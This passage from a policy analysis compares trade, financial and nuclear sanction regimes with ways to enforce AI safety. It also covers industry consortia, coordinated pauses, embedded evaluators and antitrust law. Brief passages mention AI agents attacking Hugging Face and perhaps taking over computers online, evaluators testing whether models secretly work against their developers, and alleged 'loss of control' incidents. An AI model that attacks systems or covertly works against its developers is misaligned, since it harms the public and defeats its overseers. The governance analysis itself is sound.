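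Export controls could be used to penalise reckless AI development with fairly small changes. The Commerce Department already judges licence applications partly by how a country enforces export controls. It could also consider whether a developer admits inspectors, reports its large training runs and submits its models for testing. Congress could pass a law that loosens restrictions once inspectors have confirmed compliance for a fixed period. But China would have to believe that Washington would keep to these terms, and it has recently seen American controls tightened, suspended and eased in exchange for payment, for reasons unrelated to safety.

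## Treaties and financial blacklists that penalise outsiders

Four older regimes come closer than the American chip controls to what an AI coalition would need, because under them a state can usually earn better treatment by changing its conduct. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in gases that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in chemicals that could become weapons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depends on UN and national sanctions against states that seek a bomb.

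### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its minimum-participation clause required at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of world CFC consumption, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. It took effect in January 1989 with about 30 members.

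UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current rules on trade with outsiders. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to ban imports of products on a list of goods containing CFCs, which came to include refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose foreign suppliers of CFCs and foreign customers for its appliances.

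Article 4 lets an outsider escape these bans without joining if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted the data to show it. The article also treats a member as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. Otherwise, a state could have ratified the mild original treaty of 1987 and ignored the limits on the many chemicals the parties have added since. An AI coalition would need a similar rule, since its first limits would soon be out of date.

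The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty, because a drug designed with a forbidden model looks like any other drug.

Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay for replacing CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover the additional costs of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, argues that developing countries could have bargained for more money and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable.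 A country could build new CFC factories during the delay and then have more to lose by complying.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade ban's contribution to this success is disputed. Barrett argues, as described earlier, that the ban made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, fits this account well. The threat to those exports is usually given as a reason it joined in 1992. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) also found that countries ratified amendments to the Protocol faster when they had liberalised trade. However, governments that open their markets may also be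 more cooperative in other ways.

Sceptics point out that the largest producers needed little persuasion. The American company DuPont, the world's biggest CFC maker, announced in March 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect, that it would stop making CFCs. It was already developing substitutes to sell instead. The US government estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part.

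Both explanations can be right, because they apply to different countries. Substitutes and concern about skin cancer can explain why rich producers moved first. For poorer countries, the fund and the trade ban probably mattered more. But the trade ban could work only because substitutes kept compliance cheap. If countries had needed to give up refrigeration to keep their refrigerator exports, many would have stayed out.

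### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Its limits on sales to countries that have not joined depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much civilian industry needs it.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | Banned |
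| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Limited, including inks and dyes | Banned since 2000; for the first three years, the recipient state had to certify the use |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War | Very large, including plastics | Allowed if the recipient state certifies the use |

A certificate for a Schedule 3 chemical names the final users and includes a promise that they will neither make weapons nor pass the chemical on. The Convention required members to consider stricter measures after five years, but they have not agreed on a ban.

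These trade limits put some pressure even on the United States. American chemical companies warned the Senate that up to $600 million a year in sales would be at risk if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The limits were not the only reason for joining, because American negotiators had helped write the treaty and the country had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons.

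The limits had less influence on states that wanted the weapons or a bargaining chip. Egypt and North Korea never signed. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

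An AI coalition could borrow the idea of schedules. It might refuse to sell outsiders the chips best suited to large training runs, require a certificate for less powerful ones, and leave ordinary graphics cards unrestricted. But a certificate signed at delivery would be much less useful for chips than for chemicals unless checks continued afterwards. A factory uses up a chemical once, and an inspector can ask what it became, while a chip can be used for hospital work one month and for a forbidden training run the next.

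### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Teams of experts evaluate a country's laws and how well they work, and the FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list names those that have agreed to a plan to fix them. The black list names the worst cases, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

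The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. Its *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) lists measures against Iran such as refusing to let Iranian banks open branches abroad. For Myanmar, the FATF asks only for closer checks. It asks even less of other countries when it grey-lists a country, and American banks do not have to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country.

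The grey list works mainly through the decisions of private banks and investors. A small foreign bank usually needs an account at a large international bank to send and receive dollars. The large bank earns little from this account but could pay a heavy fine if criminals used it, so it may close the account just because the small bank's country is grey-listed. Investors may also decide that the country is not worth the risk. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) calls this "market enforcement" and finds that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

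Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, estimates that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the grey list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) puts the fall at between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, inflows would fall by $1.9 billion under the 2021 estimate and by $325 million to $650 million under the 2026 estimates.

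Part of the gap arises because the studies tried to measure different things. A listing follows a long evaluation, and banks may pull out before it ends. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from these earlier reactions, so their lower figures leave out some of the damage. Kida and Paetzold also note that several earlier studies found little or no effect. This is plausible because banks consult many other lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients. Governments may still change their laws because they fear a listing, even if the fear is exaggerated.

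A country can leave the grey list by carrying out agreed reforms. Côte d'Ivoire joined the list in October 2024 and agreed to a plan that covered bank supervision, company ownership and prosecutions. The FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026, sent a team to check and removed the country from the list that October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reported. But Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they closed.

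Iran shows how the process can stall. It agreed to a plan in 2016 but had left much of it unfinished when it expired in 2018, and the FATF has called for countermeasures since 2020. Iran has since reported progress on ratifying two UN conventions, but the FATF considers its reservations to them too broad, according to FIAU Malta's *FATF Public Statements* (2026). According to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation*, even full ratification would only lead the FATF to consider suspending the countermeasures.

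Critics complain that the FATF lists the wrong countries. In early 2025, more than half of the countries on the grey list were in Sub-Saharan Africa (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), although the largest financial centres are elsewhere. The FATF (2024) responded to such complaints by prioritising reviews of its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. The least developed countries now face active review only if they pose a significant risk, and may get two years to improve first. The FATF thought this could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

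A second complaint is that countries pass the right laws without enforcing them. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap poor countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF's own evaluations give this some support, since they rated 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Money laundering is secret, so nobody knows how much the lists prevent. If an AI coalition graded governments on their safety laws, they could pass many new laws but have few competent inspectors to enforce them.

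### North Korea and Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. It sets no penalty for breaking this ban, and a member may leave with three months' notice. The pressure on North Korea and Iran came instead from the UN Security Council and from individual governments.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. By the early 1990s, inspectors suspected it of hiding plutonium, the explosive material for one type of bomb. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

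The UN imposed sanctions only after that test. It tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017, banning North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capping the country's oil imports. China's imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, but by then North Korea had tested six bombs. It has since made up some of the loss by stealing cryptocurrency and selling weapons to Russia. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

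Iran came under UN sanctions much earlier in its programme, in December 2006, but still expanded from a few hundred enrichment centrifuges that year to about 19,000 in 2013. But an American and European campaign from 2012 cut its oil sales by more than half, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The agreement increased the time Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States withdrew, Iran built up more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by June 2025, which inspectors considered enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It had not tested a bomb by the end of that year.

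Iran and North Korea paused their nuclear programmes longest under agreements that offered them something in return. Sanctions helped to produce the Iranian agreement because Iran had oil to sell and wanted access to foreign banks. Iran also faced sabotage and the threat of attack, so the agreement cannot be attributed to sanctions alone. North Korea had much less trade to lose, and China would not let North Korea's economy collapse. The UN also penalised Iran while it was still far from having a nuclear weapon, but penalised North Korea only after it had built one.

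### How AI compares

The table compares the four regimes. "Alternative" means what a state can use in place of the thing it gives up.

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | FATF | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty** | Lost trade in certain chemicals and products | Lost supplies of certain chemicals | Lost capital, and near-exclusion from banking for the worst cases | From limits on nuclear supplies to a near-embargo |
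| **Detection** | Good, through air samples and trade records | Good at declared factories, poor for hidden stocks | Good for laws, poor for enforcement | Good for reactors, poorer for enrichment plants |
| **Alternative** | Cheap new refrigerants | Conventional weapons | Legitimate finance | A nuclear ally, for states that have one |
| **Way back** | Join, or prove compliance | Join | Complete a plan and pass an inspection | Negotiate |
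| **Powerful violators** | Pressure, without a trade ban | Loss of status | Suspension of membership | Five legal exceptions, and others in practice |

The nearest AI equivalent is the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). An international agency would certify how each state regulates frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This penalty might be about the right size for most countries. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses would lose far more by going without chips than by adopting safety rules, much as losing exports would have hurt South Korea more than giving up CFCs. The comparison fails for a government that expects AI to decide whether it survives, since North Korea endured a near-embargo for nuclear weapons, which could deter attack but not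 let it dominate the world.

Belfield argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the items that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This makes it easier for a coalition to count chips, but it would still learn little about how their owners use them. Violations of the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect because CFCs escape into the air. Even so, emissions of one banned gas rose for about five years before scientists reported the increase in 2018, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A training run releases no such gas, and a coalition that took five years to detect one would be too late.

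The Montreal analogy is weakest on alternatives. Replacement refrigerants kept food just as cold as CFCs had, but a state that gives up the most capable AI has no equally capable replacement. How much this matters depends on what the coalition asks. A rule that requires only testing and inspection resembles the switch to new refrigerants, because developers keep nearly the same product at a somewhat higher price. A ban on training above a certain size is closer to the NPT, and members would have to offer security or a share of the benefits to make up for what they had denied others.

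The FATF offers the best model for lifting penalties when an outsider reforms. An AI coalition could publish the faults it had found, agree on a plan with the government concerned and end the penalty once a visit confirmed that the faults were fixed. It could also copy the Protocol's exemption for outsiders that comply, which would let China accept inspections without joining an American-led group. The FATF can reasonably give a country two years to improve its banking laws, but that would be a long time to leave a reckless laboratory running, and a developer that reformed afterwards would still have the models it had trained. A coalition would have to suspend the dangerous work first and use the plan to decide when that work could resume.

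All four regimes have been gentler with powerful states. Members of the Montreal Protocol left China to close its own illegal CFC producers, and it had largely done so by 2019. Russia lost its seat on the chemical weapons body's executive council in 2023, five years after Britain accused it of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. That same year, the FATF suspended Russia's membership after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, from their main trade restriction.

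For AI this is a much greater problem, because the strongest states are also the most likely to build the most dangerous systems. The Iran nuclear agreement contained one solution. If any of several participants complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. An AI council could use a similar rule to stop the United States or China from blocking a penalty, but it could not make them apply one. Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions on Iran invalid and refused to enforce them.

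## Consortia of AI companies and their power over members

Every regime described so far needed governments to agree first, which can take years. The handful of companies that build nearly all frontier AI could set rules for one another sooner. A company can respond to a rival's conduct by publishing what it knows, withholding something the rival wants, or abandoning its own restraint, but it cannot fine the rival, search its offices or prosecute its managers.

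### What one company can do to another

Publicity is the easiest penalty for a consortium to impose. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did worse on jailbreak tests than on some others. Each company could reply that it had since released a better model. The tests also required both companies' consent, because each relaxed some safeguards for them, so a company that expected bad results could have declined.

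A consortium can also expel a member, which then loses some reputation and access to whatever the members share. That may include warnings about new threats, but withholding those warnings is a poor penalty. A company that doesn't hear about a new way to steal model weights is easier to steal from, and the thief can then use the model against anyone. A consortium would do better to keep sending safety warnings to a company it has expelled and withhold other benefits instead.

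Suppliers have the most power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI developers, and Nvidia designs most of the chips they use. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so cutting off these customers would damage their own investments. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so other companies could not quickly stop its work by refusing to supply it. If several companies jointly refused to deal with a rival, that would be a group boycott, which competition law may forbid.

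A company acting alone has more freedom than a consortium. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, so losing access to one rival's tools was no great obstacle.

A company can also threaten to abandon its own restraint if a rival does. As described earlier, this threat works better between two evenly matched companies than in a larger group.

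### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a small consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The members support a fund for independent safety research and have a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works.

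Members of the Frontier Model Forum must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. The Forum has published no penalty for a member that breaks its own safety framework or withholds information about a threat, and no procedure for expelling a member. Its confidential agreements may contain penalties, but secret penalties could not reassure anyone outside the Forum. The Forum also publishes reports on good practice. Its report on third-party assessments describes them as a complement to a company's internal safety processes and leaves out audits of compliance with regulations.

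Expulsion would be a weak threat in any case. Elon Musk's company xAI built frontier models without belonging to the Forum, so an expelled company could expect to do the same. The threat would be stronger if members had more to lose. Felstead suggests that companies could pool computing power for safety tests, which would particularly help smaller developers. The risk of losing access to the pool would make small developers that relied on it more reluctant to break the rules, but it would have little effect on Google.

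### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for joint restraint among companies is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
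5. Developers resume work once they have met set safety thresholds.

According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The five steps specify what triggers and lifts the pause, but who adjudicates depends on which of four versions the developers adopt.

In the first, voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and one that doesn't faces only public pressure. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so the state can punish a developer that refuses.

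After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed other development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. This resembled a voluntary pause. No other developer was obliged to pause too, and no agreed threshold determined when OpenAI could resume.

A formal agreement to pause development could include a penalty, such as a deposit that a developer loses if it continues. But Felstead warns that commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause look like an unlawful agreement among competitors. A shared auditor can warn other developers about a dangerous capability without revealing how the model works.

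Both versions make each developer depend on the others' test results. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test in a given year. A developer that pauses only when its own models fail has a 10 per cent chance of pausing. If any failure stops all five, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The leader would lose the most from these extra pauses, while a laggard might welcome them. Developers would therefore argue over what counts as "related" work, and other developers would also hope for a company in trouble to pass its test.

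### From Anthropic's pledge to Amodei's plan

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when a rival was close behind. But a close rival also needs the most reassurance before it slows down, and the change gave such a rival less.

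On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned Anthropic's June offer of a joint, verified pause into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by employees of AI companies. By pacing, Amodei meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training altogether. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet.

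His plan has three steps, although companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
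- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second could include checkpoints where a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass further safety tests before its developer continued. Companies could also limit the compute they use, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei does not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as preferring regulation because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

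Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same kind of access. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

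Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Meta had also been slow to join a voluntary government review of new models. Hale reported in June that the White House was still urging it to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had done so (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

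Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay ahead, so rivals have a reason to doubt the plan even if they accept everything Amodei writes about the danger.

### The White House accord

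Meta did sign the next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which required less of companies. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with Amodei and OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing any faults. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

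The accord neither limits the pace of development nor creates a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House announced no way to enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already made voluntary commitments in July 2023 that included outside security testing before release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The newer promise covers more, including training and the company's own controls, but like the earlier commitments it has no agreed penalty.

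On 3 December the companies and the government set dates for some of the accord's measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Few of the promises made that autumn had produced results by then.

| Promise | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with access like an employee's | First evaluator named in September, with terms of access still open in October |
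| OpenAI: the same | Agreements with four assessors in November, with narrower access and reports still to come |
| Accord: internal team and external auditor | Due by 31 December |
| Accord: meeting of the board committee, minimum standards for controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Amodei's second step: limits on the rate of progress | Not part of the accord |

### Evaluators inside the companies

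OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but explains how far the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

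Assessors also have limited contact with OpenAI's staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

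Publicity is the only penalty assessors can impose, so the rules on what they may publish matter most. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since a published refusal would look bad.

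Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies were already business partners, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

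Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

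Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can choose its evaluators, set the limits of their inspections and let their contracts run out, and evaluators that displease it may lose access to the models they study. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as a "lopsided power dynamic".

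Even a determined evaluator can miss a great deal. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation without penalties. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. The association required every member to accept the programme's principles and work towards its codes on pollution, plant safety and emergencies. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members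 that fell short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government, adjusted for toxicity and for each factory's size and industry. Companies that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies may have joined for the reputation and left the expense of improving to others.

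In two later studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut its accidents by about 69 per cent. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. If AI companies behaved the same way, a consortium without penalties might lead them to protect their models better from theft but do little about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

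The American association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. An accord that asks each company to hire its own auditor is closer to this later version from the start, although the chemical companies at least had a common standard to meet.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

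All American nuclear operators belong to INPO. About every two years, a team of its staff and engineers from other operators visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's results at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise an operator's premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer, NEIL, considers the grades when it sets them. NEIL also requires operators to belong to INPO, and federal rules oblige them to insure against the cost of making a damaged reactor safe, so an operator that left INPO could have trouble staying in business.

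The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence over its members also depended on the state. INPO criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that management was at fault, and early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired.

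Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The decline was not all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

### What AI companies share with nuclear operators

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
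| **Inspection** | Self-assessment | Regular visits by staff and peers | Pilots on terms each company negotiates |
| **Who sees the results** | Mainly the company | All chief executives and the insurer | The public, after redactions |
| **Cost of a bad result** | Small | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Bad publicity |
| **State power behind it** | General environmental law | A regulator that can close a plant | State laws and lawsuits |
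| **Competition among members** | Strong | Weak in the early decades | Very strong |

AI companies are few enough to watch one another, and one company's accident can hurt them all. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei urged all frontier companies to act as though it had happened to them. But an AI company may also gain customers when a rival's model misbehaves. Nuclear operators had more reason to help a struggling plant, partly because since 1975 the law has required every operator to contribute if an accident at any American reactor causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers.

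Governments already provide some enforcement of the AI companies' promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can be expensive, but it usually comes after the harm, whereas the NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed until its management changed. No federal agency licenses frontier training in a comparable way.

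Insurance would be easier to copy. AI developers could create a mutual insurer that bases each member's premium on its inspection results. If a developer needed $10 billion of cover and a bad inspection raised its premium from 1 to 2 per cent of that amount, it would pay an extra $100 million a year, a hundred times the $1 million fine under the state laws. But a careless developer could go without cover unless a law or its largest customers required it. The insurer would also need to grade developers reliably. INPO's inspectors could count emergency shutdowns, but AI evaluators still struggle to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

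Competition is the hardest difference to overcome. In INPO's early decades, most nuclear operators sold electricity at regulated prices in separate regions, so they could share their methods without losing customers. AI companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the direct comparisons that made INPO's grades effective. If AI companies did compare results and then agreed on who should slow down, competitors would be deciding together how much to produce.

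## Competition law and agreements to slow down

When competitors decide together how much to produce, American courts usually treat them as a cartel, whatever their reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers and rivals can also sue for three times what they lost. If a court found that a joint delay in releasing AI models had cost American customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, and the customers could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

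Almost every business contract restrains trade in some way, so courts read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, or automatically. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide customers or limit output, the court will not consider why they did it.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, perhaps by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less harmful way. Defendants win most cases of this kind, so Holland & Knight expects the court's choice of method to decide any case about a slowdown.

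### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, companies have to defend an agreement by its effects on competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would reward cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so only Congress could exempt an industry from it as too dangerous.

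The Court has been just as firm with other good causes. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, but in 1990 the Court held that their boycott was automatically illegal.

### Group boycotts

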